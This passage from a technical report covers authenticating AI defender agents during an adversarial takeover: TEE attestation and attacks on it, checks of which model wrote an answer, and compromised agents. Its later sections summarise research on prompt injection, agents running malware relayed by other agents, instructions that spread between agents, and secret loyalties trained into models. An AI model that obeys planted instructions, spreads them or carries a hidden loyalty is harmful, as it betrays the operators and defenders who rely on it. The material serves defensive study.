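The weights are usually loaded after the virtual machine starts, from a disk or over the network, so the startup measurement doesn't cover them. The GPU's 64 records don't cover them either. A measured program in the virtual machine therefore has to hash the weights and either reject them if the hash is wrong or add the hash to the report. A model with 229 billion four-bit parameters takes up about 115 gigabytes. Hashing it at an assumed speed of two gigabytes per second would take about a minute, so B should hash the weights when the agent starts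 rather than when A's message arrives.

The system prompt is far smaller than the model's weights, but it matters as much, because one added sentence telling the agent to obey a certain sender would change what the agent does without changing the weights.

Tools are harder to cover because many run on other companies' servers, and the model itself may too. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran agents in a TEE and had them call OpenAI's GPT-5.1 over the internet. A report from that TEE can show that the agent's code contacts the genuine service, but it contains no measurement of the model behind it. A defender agent that uses a model this way has to trust the provider about the model, which is the most important part.

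Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a common program for managing groups of servers, can also open a command line with full rights in a confidential virtual machine that is already running. *M* would not change, because it describes the machine only at startup. Their system measures the application again while it runs, releases keys only to the application, and turns off functions that would let an administrator copy its memory.

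An agent keeps changing as it runs: it reads documents, takes notes, and may write and run new code. None of this alters an approved hash, so even a new attestation report every minute wouldn't reveal a prompt injection. B could have the TEE sign a hash of everything the agent reads along with each order the agent sends. Bicakci proposes a record of this kind that links each input to the model, the instructions and the output. The record would help investigators find the planted document afterwards, but A would hardly have time to inspect B's inputs before acting.

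### Approving a hash without showing the weights

A needs to know the right hash, but it doesn't need a copy of the software. The SHA-256 hash of a set of weights is 32 bytes long, and the weights can't practically be reconstructed from it. B can therefore prove that it is running an approved model while keeping the model secret.

Hashing a short text may not keep it secret. An adversary that guesses the wording of B's system prompt can confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the result with B's hash. B can prevent this by hashing the prompt together with a long random string that it reveals only to the approver.

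Someone has to decide which hashes A should accept. The model's developer knows whether the weights are the ones it trained, and B knows whether the prompt and tools are the ones it intended. But approval from either would do little to reassure a competitor, since B could approve anything. Bicakci's design, for a public agency that uses AI to help assess grant proposals, has an independent auditor decide which hashes to accept. The agency hides its model and marking scheme from applicants, who might otherwise tailor their proposals to the model, but the auditor can verify that the agency used the ones it declared.

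For defender agents, the auditor could be a government institute that examines the weights, prompt and code before a crisis and signs their hashes. B's competitors might accept that, but Beijing would be unlikely to show its weights to an American institute. Bicakci describes research on running safety tests inside a TEE, so that outsiders can verify that a particular model achieved particular results without seeing its weights or trusting the auditor's staff. Two governments could agree on the tests and exchange only hashes and results. The tests would detect only the behaviour they were designed to detect, and a model might hide behaviour that they don't trigger.

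Whoever signs the list of approved hashes becomes another target for a voucher takeover. The list also needs a new entry for every change, since even a one-character correction to the prompt produces a new hash. During an attack, B may need to change its agents within minutes. It would be sensible to approve the parts separately, so that a new prompt doesn't require another review of the weights, and to approve some spare versions in advance.

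Cryptographic proofs can also show, without a TEE, that a particular model produced an answer, but Bicakci considers them far too slow for models with tens of billions of parameters.

### What the protection costs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the performance overhead on one server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode on, and again with both off. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low overhead figures, but they also published the high ones.

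| Workload | Loss of speed in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight GPUs, long answers | 2.8–3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight GPUs, short answers | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters), one GPU, unpatched software | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (72 billion parameters), one GPU, patched software | 1.2% (median) |
| Training a model with 41 billion parameters, eight GPUs | 13% |

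In the MiniMax runs, the server handled 32 requests at once, each with 1,024 input tokens (words or parts of words). Long answers had 2,048 tokens and short ones had 256. The server ran SGLang with patches for confidential mode.

The slowdown comes from communication, while the calculations run at almost full speed. Every command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the serving program sent about 185 commands for each step of an answer, which added about 2.3 milliseconds per step. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. The delay from encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid, and it is greatest while the model is processing its input.

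Defender agents would probably read long logs and write short orders, so the favourable figures in the table may not apply to them. In separate runs with 256-token answers, MiniMax on four GPUs lost 9% of its speed with inputs of about 4,000 tokens and 14.5% with inputs of about 32,000. Over the same range, the loss fell from 11% to 2% for a larger Qwen model, which was spread over eight GPUs in a way that needs less traffic between them.

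Schambach and colleagues measured an overhead of 35% to 63% for a small model on one H200, an older GPU. That roughly matches the results for unpatched software, so operators should test their own set-up before a crisis. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation takes, but Jin and colleagues did, in an Amazon cloud TEE that has no GPU. Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5, which is negligible compared with the seconds their agents needed to write a reply.

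### Forged reports and stolen keys

Researchers have broken every major TEE for servers at least once. Some attacks expose secrets in protected memory, which harms B but doesn't mislead A. The attacks that matter most for authentication let an attacker forge a report or steal the key that signs it.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. They built it from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000.

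Three other attacks need only software. Schlüter and Shinde of ETH Zurich published the first, *RMPocalypse*, in 2025. ETH Zurich disclosed the second, Fabricked, in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. Shen and Qin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published the third in May 2026.

| Attack | Access needed | Effect | Maker's response |
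|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access to the server | Steals a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine, so the attacker can sign reports about any software | Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope |
| RMPocalypse | Administrator rights on the host | Forges reports and opens protected memory on three generations of AMD processors | AMD acknowledged the flaw and issued updates |
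| Fabricked | Control of the host's software | Forges reports and opens protected memory on AMD processors | AMD issued updates |
| Shen and Qin's attack | Administrator rights on the host and the ability to replace its firmware | Steals the root secret of a first-generation SEV-SNP chip, so the attacker can forge reports for any firmware version | AMD published a security notice and patched the first step |

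AMD gave the flaw behind RMPocalypse a severity score of 5.9, according to The Hacker News (2025). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-0033* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government database of security flaws, rates it as medium. A moderate score makes sense for ordinary customers, because the attacker must already be an administrator. But TEEs exist to protect programs from administrators, and the models in AISI's hardest test were trying to get an administrator's login.

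Shen and Qin's attack extracts the secret at the top of the hash chain, which lets the attacker compute the seed for every firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't written yet. The secret is burned into the chip, so no update can replace it. Installing AMD's patch doesn't make a chip safe either, because an attacker who controls the host can reinstall the old firmware and attack through that. A should therefore reject all first-generation SEV-SNP chips, whatever firmware version they report.

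The physical attacks will remain possible for longer. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to change existing processors' memory encryption with an update. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. AMD responded similarly to a different physical attack, reported by researchers in Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham, writing in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that the attack was outside its published threat model.

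TDX has also had software vulnerabilities. Breckenridge and colleagues cite an attack that gave a malicious hypervisor access to the memory of TDX virtual machines. They recommend that verifiers require a minimum platform version and reject any machine with live migration enabled, a risky feature that moves a running virtual machine to another server. AMD has released mitigations for another flaw, described in its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, that could let a hypervisor disrupt a confidential virtual machine while it runs. A may not detect this type of attack by checking the machine's report, because the machine started with approved software and the report is genuine.

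NVIDIA's GPU protection depends on the processor's. With their stolen Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could pass off an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, and they ran AI workloads without any protection while passing both the processor and GPU checks. If A asks B for both reports, the GPU report adds less security than it seems to, because one stolen processor key can defeat both checks.

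### If the adversary controls a data centre

Server TEEs rely on the data centre's operator to keep attackers away from the hardware. An adversary that had taken over a data centre would have administrator rights on every host in it. Because the adversary is software, it could not attach a device to a server itself, but it might pay a technician to do so or trick one into doing it.

If A accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, the adversary can use a key stolen from one server to vouch for impostors in any building. Suppose A accepts machines in 200 data centres and the adversary has, as an invented figure, a 2% chance of stealing a key from each, independently. Its chance of getting at least one key is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. With only five data centres, the chance is about 10%. A should therefore keep a list of the individual chips that B has registered and reject all others.

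Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists, along with checks that a machine is in a secure location. A list of chips works only if the chip's own key signs the reports. AMD also lets cloud companies load their own signing keys, which A should not accept.

B may also have genuine agents in the captured data centre. The adversary can switch them off or disconnect them, since TEEs don't guarantee that a program keeps running. But the adversary might gain more by leaving them on and giving them false logs, which it could do because a TEE protects an agent's memory while the host still controls its network connection and disks. B's agent would then send A a sincere but mistaken warning about a healthy server, correctly signed and fully attested.

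An attestation report doesn't show who controls the building, so A has to learn from B's staff or another source that the site has been taken over. A should then stop trusting the site's chips and any credentials that machines there have issued. Breckenridge and colleagues warn that a credential from a compromised TEE remains valid afterwards, however briefly the compromise lasted.

Attestation also poses a political problem. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, and anyone with AMD's root key could certify a chip that doesn't exist. Chinese operators would have to trust that neither the companies nor the US government would do this, and American operators would have the same worry about Chinese chips. Attestation is probably most useful among operators that already trust the same makers.

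### Proof that a safeguard ran

Attestation can also show that a particular safeguard was in place. Jin and colleagues considered a developer that claims to supervise its AI agent with a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's messages and actions. Users can't verify this, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent.

In one design, an open-source guardrail and a program that controls all the agent's inputs and outputs run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which measures both. The developer's private agent is loaded afterwards and is not measured. For each answer, the TEE signs the measurement together with a hash of the user's question and the agent's answer. The user can compute the expected measurement from the public code and compare it with the signed one.

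To test the system, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the report 100 times and an answer 100 times. The checks caught every change. In tests with live agents, running in the TEE made replies 25% to 38% slower.

These results show that the proof is hard to fake, but the guardrail can still be wrong. One of the two guardrails that Jin and colleagues tried, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in a public test set, and 41% of its alarms were false. The guardrail's code is also public, so a malicious developer can search in private for messages that get past it. The researchers therefore warn against presenting proof that a guardrail ran as proof that the agent is safe.

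The gap would be even wider for defender agents, because the test set contained ordinary toxic messages, while the adversary would try to disguise a harmful order as a sensible one. For example, "Cut off server 12" is dangerous only if server 12 is healthy, which a guardrail can't determine from the message alone.

The method is more promising with a guardrail that applies a fixed rule. B could place a small non-AI program between its model and its signing key. The program would sign only orders from a short list the operators had agreed on, such as blocking one named server for up to an hour, and only a few per day. An attestation report would show A that this program is running and that nothing else can use the key. The model should run in a separate virtual machine, because an unmeasured agent that can run commands inside the TEE might bypass the program.

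Even a compromised model could not get a signature on an order to block fifty servers. The operators would also have much less to approve. A could accept B's orders within those limits without knowing which model B uses, and B could change its model or prompt during an attack without asking anyone to approve a new hash.

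## Checking which model produced an answer

Restricting B's signing key in this way helps A only if A trusts the attestation report. But B may run on older servers without a TEE, or on chips whose maker A doesn't trust. A then has to judge from the model's files or its answers whether B still runs the approved model. This check matters most in an agent takeover where the adversary has replaced B's model with its own and still uses B's key.

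Researchers designed nearly all the available tests for customers who suspect a provider of charging for an expensive model and running a cheap one. Such a provider wants to save computing power, so the tests look for changes that affect many answers. But the adversary may falsify one order and leave every other answer unchanged. It may also have copied B's weights, or it may forward A's test questions to the genuine model.

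### Signed model files and build records

A developer can sign a model as it would any other software. A program hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, and signs it. Anyone who downloads the model can check every file against the manifest. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes a tool that does this with Sigstore, a free signing service. An employee or an automated process logs in with an ordinary account, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate for a new key, valid for about ten minutes. The program signs the manifest, records the signature in a public append-only log and discards the key. The developer therefore has no long-term private key that could be stolen, but anyone who takes over the account can sign in the developer's name.

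The signature shows who signed the file but not how it was made. Developers can document that with SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard for build records, which list the source files, the build service and the settings. At level 1 the record only has to exist. At level 2 a hosted build service must create and sign it, and at level 3 the service must also keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps, so that malicious code in the build can't forge the record. A model's record could list its training code, data and starting weights. It would be harder to check than a record for ordinary software, which outsiders can often rebuild, because hardly anyone could afford to repeat a training run that took weeks.

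If the signer's account or key was safe, a valid signature rules out changes to the weights after signing, but not interference with the training beforehand. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) points out that code signing and build records tie a program to its publisher before it runs but don't guarantee its later outputs. A therefore still can't tell which file produced an answer.

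Signatures are most useful to whoever loads the file. If B's developer sends its allies a new model during an attack, they can check its signature in about a minute, the time hashing takes.

### Recomputing the answer

If A, or somebody A trusts, has the same weights, it can run them on the same input and compare the results. The check can't require identical text, because a model calculates with rounded numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware and how busy the server is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model with 235 billion parameters ran on one input 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though the settings had removed all deliberate randomness.

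Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for rounding. For each position in the answer, the model gives every possible token a score. The server adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A starting number, the seed, determines all the noise, so a verifier that knows the seed can compute the same totals:

total(token) = score(token) + *T* × noise(token)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The verifier then measures how far B's token falls short of its own choice:

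gap = total(verifier's token) − total(B's token)

As a hypothetical example, suppose the verifier's highest total is 9.1, for the "12" in "cut off server 12", and the total for "13" is 2.4. The gap is zero if B also wrote "12", and 6.7 if B wrote "13". Rounding usually changes a token only when two totals are almost equal, so a gap of 6.7 suggests that something other than rounding caused the difference.

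Checking an answer is often three to five times as fast as writing it, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each configuration. With honest servers, more than 98% of the tokens matched. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method needed 300 tokens to detect almost perfectly when a server used weights with four bits per number instead of 16. Detecting reduced precision in the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The researchers didn't test a model that an adversary had retrained.

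The researchers expect customers to check a small random sample, which is enough to find a fault that affects every answer. But if the adversary falsifies one message in 1,000 and A checks a random tenth, A has a 10% chance of catching the false one. A should therefore recompute every order that could do serious damage before acting on it, and sample only the rest. A large gap at the server's name would be strong evidence, although the experiments measured averages over many tokens rather than single words.

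A more sensitive variant, in which B also sends a compressed record of the model's internal values, detected the four-bit weights from two tokens. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a similar record that uses 258 bytes per 32 tokens. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that such records show only that the text and the internal values fit together. The adversary could write an order itself, run it through the genuine model and send the correct values. To check an order, A also needs the seed, and A should be the one to choose it so that the adversary can't try many seeds until one gives the order it wants.

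Recomputation can't establish who ran the model. An adversary with copied weights can run them on its own input and send A the output, which will match perfectly. The output will also match if the adversary gets the genuine model to answer that input. If the adversary has planted instructions in a document that B's agent read, recomputation will reproduce the harmful order, but the verifier sees the whole input and may notice the planted text.

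For the same reason, B has to reveal its prompt and possibly confidential logs. The verifier also needs the weights, which rival companies won't give each other. The model's developer or a government institute could recompute orders for these companies and sign the results, if the defenders could reach it during the attack.

### Comparing answers with a reference model

A verifier without the weights can still ask B's agent and a reference copy of the model the same questions and compare the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines several ways to do this.

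One method is to train a program to recognise each model's style. Cai and colleagues cite earlier research that reached about 98% accuracy in telling different models apart and about 80% for larger and smaller models of one series. When they tried to distinguish four models from versions with less precise weights, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. Asking a model what it is is even less reliable, because an instruction such as "You are LLaMA" in the system prompt often changes the answer.

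Another test measures how similar the answers are. If *x* and *x′* are answers from the reference model, *y* and *y′* are answers from B, and *k* counts the positions where two answers have the same token, the test computes:

difference = average *k*(*x*, *x′*) + average *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

If both sides run the same model, answers from different sides resemble each other as much as answers from the same side, so the result is close to zero. To check whether a result could be due to chance, the verifier shuffles the answers between the two groups 1,000 times and counts how often the shuffled result is at least as large as the original.

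Cai and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 5%. For the smaller models, the test detected the less precise versions in fewer than 20% of trials, and often in about 5%, no better than chance. The false-alarm rate would also be a problem for B's thousand copies, since about 50 of them would wrongly fail the test.

Defenders needn't worry much about slightly less precise weights, and the adversary's own model might differ more from B's, which would make it easier to detect. But the adversary could evade the test in several ways. Cai and colleagues describe providers that recognise test questions and send them to the genuine model while a cheaper one answers everything else. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) shows that a provider can cheaply tune a weaker model to pass such tests as a stronger one. An adversary that runs B's own weights would pass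 the test without having to evade it, because it is using the same model.

These tests also reveal little about any single message. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each answer is for the claimed model, compared with a typical answer, but it still needs a batch of answers because occasional substitution can't be detected from one response. A could use such tests outside a crisis to find a clumsy replacement, but not to decide whether to obey an order.

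### Secret questions

Some developers put a fingerprint in a model to recognise stolen copies. *EverTracer* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The developer writes secret questions with unusual fixed answers, trains the model on them, and later asks a suspect model the same questions. The share of questions that get the expected answer is called the fingerprint success rate. The fingerprint is a harmless backdoor, meaning a hidden response to a trigger.

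Company B could give A a list of such questions before a crisis. Asking one takes a single exchange, and an impostor with an unrelated model would almost certainly fail. But the adversary could record the question and the answer, so each question would work only once. It could also forward the question to B's real agent.

An exact copy of the model passes the test, because the fingerprint is in the weights. Further training may not remove it. *CTCC* (2025) presents a fingerprint intended to survive a thief's attempts to retrain the model, merge it with another or cut parts out. This durability helps an owner trace a stolen model, but it is a disadvantage for A because a copy retrained to obey the adversary might still answer correctly.

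A could use the questions for attribution instead. If an attacking agent answers one of company B's secret questions correctly, it is probably running B's weights or has access to them. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that it isn't, because the adversary can alter what the model writes. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports attacks on a fingerprint based on which of two words a model prefers. When attackers knew only the general method, nearly all their copies were still detected, but attackers who knew the secret prompts and words could evade detection entirely. The questions therefore have to stay secret until someone needs them.

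### Proofs that hide the weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the secret is the weights. B proves that it holds weights matching a commitment, and that running them on this input gives this answer. The commitment is a short string that, like a hash, ties B to specific weights without revealing them.

It may seem odd that A could check a calculation without repeating it. A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s gives the idea. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose B claims that table *W* times table *X* gives table *Y*, and each has *n* rows and *n* columns. A picks a column *r* of *n* random numbers and tests whether:

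*W*(*Xr*) = *Yr*

Multiplying the tables directly takes *n*³ multiplications, but the test takes only 3*n*². For *n* = 10,000, the test takes 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime *p*, a wrong *Y* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. In this simple version, A has to see *W*, which contains the weights. Zero-knowledge systems instead make related random checks on committed values.

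A cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer is quick to check but slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, an earlier system, on a model with 7 billion parameters. The proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check.

Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports a proving time of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token for a model with 32 billion parameters. That is 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM, partly because of a faster GPU. At that rate, a proof for 1,024 tokens would take 16 to 25 seconds, which is short enough for A to wait. A proof for a log of 30,000 tokens would take at least 8 to 12 minutes. But *Sable* doesn't yet hide the weights. FlashProve does, and according to *Sable* its proving time per active parameter is in about the same range, though only for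 texts of 1,024 tokens.

Most of these systems prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while real servers use rounded fractions. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher, notes that the two can give different answers, in which case an honest provider has no valid proof. Song's system checks the real calculation, proving only random samples of it to save work. Its proof for a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) took 450 seconds of GPU time, and checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds.

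Song designed the samples to catch providers that cut costs. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. If a false order took up 20 of an answer's 2,000 tokens, 105 samples of random tokens would all miss it with probability 0.99^105, or about 35%. An adversary that could keep making new proofs would succeed after about three attempts on average. Song acknowledges that his guarantee doesn't cover small changes to an answer, but these are the main danger for defender agents.

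The lightweight scheme in *Towards Verifiable AI* is far faster. B commits to all the internal values of a run in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values and weights along a random path through the model. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds. However, the scheme exposes some weights, and its security relies on measured differences between models' internal values instead of a hard mathematical problem. That is enough to discourage a dishonest provider, but it is weaker against an adversary that can search for exceptions.

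Even a complete proof identifies the model only if the commitment is to that model's weights. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that a proof may show only that some private weights produce the answer, not that they are the declared model's. The developer or an auditor should therefore sign the commitment to the approved weights. An adversary that has copied those weights can still produce valid proofs, so B's agent should sign each proof together with A's nonce, using its own key.

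### An identity document for each part of an agent

Besides its model, an agent has a prompt, tools and code that connects them, and different methods suit checking different parts. Grigor and colleagues' VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) framework lets A check each part separately. It assumes that whoever controls the agent's host machine may swap the model, change its inputs or invent its outputs.

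B publishes an Agent Identity Document (AID), which lists the model and every tool and specifies how to verify each one. The agent's ID is a hash of the document:

ID = H((model, how to verify it), (tool 1, how to verify it), ...)

A tool's proof might be an attestation report, and a small model's might be a zero-knowledge proof. Grigor and colleagues prove that the combination is secure against any adversary that can defeat none of the individual methods, so one weak method can make the whole combination insecure. Copies with the same set-up have the same ID, so A still needs a certificate to tell copy 411 from copy 412.

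Suppose B's agent runs on a rented server and uses a model from an outside provider, P. Neither A nor B can inspect P's machines, and P doesn't offer any proofs. VET can then use a Web Proof, a signed record of an encrypted web connection:

1. The AID names P's model and web address. It also contains hashes of the code that writes requests and reads replies, and the public key of a notary, an independent server that witnesses the connection.
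2. B's agent and the notary set up a TLS connection to P together, in such a way that neither can complete it alone.
3. B's agent sends its request and reads P's reply. The notary can't read either.
4. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange.
5. B's agent sends A the order, the relevant parts of the exchange and the notary's signature. It can leave out its password for P's service and other secrets.
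6. A checks the signature, that P's server was at the other end, that the exchange fits the code named in the AID, and that the order appears in P's reply.

Suppose the adversary now takes over the rented server and B's private key. The adversary can then sign any order as B, but it can't forge a reply from P. Running a stolen copy of the model elsewhere doesn't help, because the reply has to come from P's server.

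The adversary can still send P's model a request of its own. The code named in the AID limits the form of the request, but the adversary might fill it with false logs that lead the model to recommend cutting off server 12. VET addresses this with a separate proof for each source of information. That works for data from an outside website, but B's logs come from B's own servers, and no outside party can confirm them.

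VET also assumes that P is honest. The Web Proof shows that P's server sent the reply, but A has to trust P about which model wrote it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for programs that fetch web data, where proving the source doesn't prove that the data are correct. A dishonest notary could also sign false records, so Grigor and colleagues suggest splitting its role among several parties.

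They also acknowledge that an adversary could replay an old proof, or ask the model several times and show only the reply it prefers. A could prevent replays by requiring its nonce in the request. It could make selective reporting harder by setting a short deadline, although a fast adversary might still get several replies before then.

Web Proofs add a modest delay. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a direct call took 1.8 seconds on average, while the first call with a Web Proof took 2.5 seconds. The 32nd took 6.6 seconds because each request repeats the whole conversation. Size limits may be a bigger obstacle. The researchers' own notary handled up to 64 kilobytes in each direction per session, or roughly 16,000 tokens of English text, and a defender agent may need to read much longer logs.

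### Speed during an attack

A has minutes to decide, and the adversary may know exactly which check it will use.

| Method | Time for one order | With copied weights, can the adversary pass? | By using the genuine model, can it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Probably seconds, if a trusted party has the weights | Yes, with an input it chose | Yes, with an input it chose |
| Output comparison | Too slow, because it needs many answers | Yes | Yes |
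| Secret question | Seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Full zero-knowledge proof | Under a minute for short texts, many minutes for long ones | Yes | Yes, if it can also get the proof |
| Web Proof | About 1 to 5 seconds extra | No, if the provider is honest | Yes, with an input it chose |

B's private key stops an impostor in all of these cases, provided that B's agent signs the evidence along with the order. If the adversary has taken over B's server, it can use the key, and A's best remaining protection is to inspect the input. Recomputation and Web Proofs are the most practical choices during an attack because they are fast and can show A what the model read, which A can then compare with its own logs. If B refuses to reveal the input, A learns only that a good model gave the order, and that model may have been given false information.

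## Genuine agents that serve the adversary

Copy 412 of B's defender agent began working for the adversary after reading a planted log file, but it can still pass every check described so far. Its key, certificate and attestation report are genuine, and the approved model wrote its answers, but none of this shows whom it works for. Otsuka and colleagues call the missing check semantic intent verification and list it among five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes.

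### How many hostile agents a good check admits

In a hypothetical example, a group of defenders receives applications from 1,000 agents, of which 950 are loyal, 30 are impostors and 20 are compromised. The group's check passes 1% of impostors and 95% of agents with genuine credentials. The other 5% fail because of expired certificates or broken connections.

| Applicants | Number | Chance of passing | Admitted |
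|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal agents | 950 | 95% | 902.5 |
| Impostors | 30 | 1% | 0.3 |
| Compromised agents | 20 | 95% | 19 |

The group admits about 19.3 hostile agents, and 19 of them, or 98%, hold genuine credentials. Making the check a hundred times stricter on impostors would only reduce the total to about 19.0.

For an agent with genuine credentials, passing the check is no evidence of loyalty. Bayes' rule gives the odds that such an agent is compromised:

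odds after the check = odds before × P(pass if compromised) / P(pass if loyal)

The odds before the check are 20 to 950, or about 1 to 48. Both kinds of agent pass 95% of the time, so the last factor is 1 and the odds stay the same. A useful check has to pass compromised agents less often than loyal ones, so it must test something that differs between them. That difference depends on how the agent came to serve the adversary.

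### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

A prompt-injected agent differs from a loyal one only in the text in its current session. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that measured how often such attacks work. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email, a web page or a code comment, and had to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to show no sign of it.

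Every model failed some of the time. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and in 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a 0.5% success rate, an adversary would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 139 independent attempts. An adversary that can write to the logs B's agents read could make thousands of attempts. Participants had the unusual advantage of seeing the whole conversation before they wrote their text. But they had only one turn, so the competition didn't test deceptions that build up over several messages. Newer models may also do better. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

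A defender agent also receives messages from other agents, and a model might obey those more readily than it obeys a person. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) reports attempts to get 18 models from mid-2025 to install malware. Seventeen did so when the request came from the user, and 15 when it was in a document the agent retrieved. All 18 did so when a second agent had read the document and passed the command on.

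These counts probably exaggerate the difference. A model that ran the malware once in up to 18 trials counted as vulnerable, the same as one that ran it every time. The receiving agent's only job was also to run the other agent's commands, whereas A's agent doesn't have to run commands from B's. Still, three models that had refused the command when it appeared in a document ran it when another agent passed it on. In the direct test, five models recognised the command as malicious and ran it anyway, so an agent that notices an attack may still carry it out.

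### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

Some planted instructions also tell the agent to pass them on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to develop such instructions. In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers gave one of them a goal to spread by messaging the others. When the goal was AI supremacy, it took hold among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

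In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and lost their memory of the conversation afterwards, so a virus could survive only in their files. Each virus here carried an instruction to do something specific, from writing an advertisement to deleting a user's files. An agent with the virus in its standing instructions infected its next partner in 55% of meetings. With the virus in some other file, the rate was 17%, mostly because the agent never brought the subject up. The researchers' rough rule is that a virus tends to spread exponentially once each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the chance of infection per meeting, so at 55% two meetings are enough.

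Resistance varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused these viruses completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in an agent's standing instructions gave nearly total protection, even after the researchers tried to breed viruses that could overcome it. Some warned agents also persuaded their infected partners to delete the virus. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, the researchers found several attempts to spread viruses, but none was very successful.

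B should include such a warning. But the warning describes messages designed to spread, and a single false order about server 12 contains no request to pass it on.

Infection rates also fell substantially when agents believed they were talking over a social network. One agent explained its refusal partly by saying "I can't verify you're legitimate". A valid signature from a compromised B would remove that objection, so authentication could make A's model more likely to accept a malicious message. A's software should therefore tell the model only that B's key signed the message, and not describe the message as trusted.

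*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested self-spreading instructions against unmodified copies of OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents continuously. The instructions succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models, and spread through up to five agents in a row. As in the pair experiment, the lasting infections were in a file that the agent loads at every start and is allowed to rewrite.

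To protect that file, B can make it read-only for the agent and include its hash in the attestation report, so that an altered file fails the check at the next start. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, running agents in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the machine, stopped the worm completely, but they found hardly any public installations with effective controls switched on. These measures don't remove instructions that exist only in the current session, and copy 412 could do a lot of damage before its next restart.

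### Loyalties planted in training

The adversary may have tampered with B's model before B installed it. It could have planted a backdoor with a fixed trigger, or a secret loyalty, which makes the model covertly favour a particular party whenever an opportunity arises. The developer would then sign the compromised weights, and every later check of them would pass. Unlike a prompt injection, which affects one session, a planted loyalty is present in all of B's thousand copies.

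Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, used 60,237 synthetic conversations to train a loyalty of this kind into three Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models learned to encourage violence or sabotage in favour of one politician when a user already held extreme views that would help that politician. The training data also contained near misses in which the model refused, such as the same conversation about a different politician.

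The loyalty appeared in about 70% of suitable new conversations. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations about the relevant politician when the user showed no such views, and in at most 1% of conversations about another politician. In ordinary chats, the models behaved almost exactly as before.

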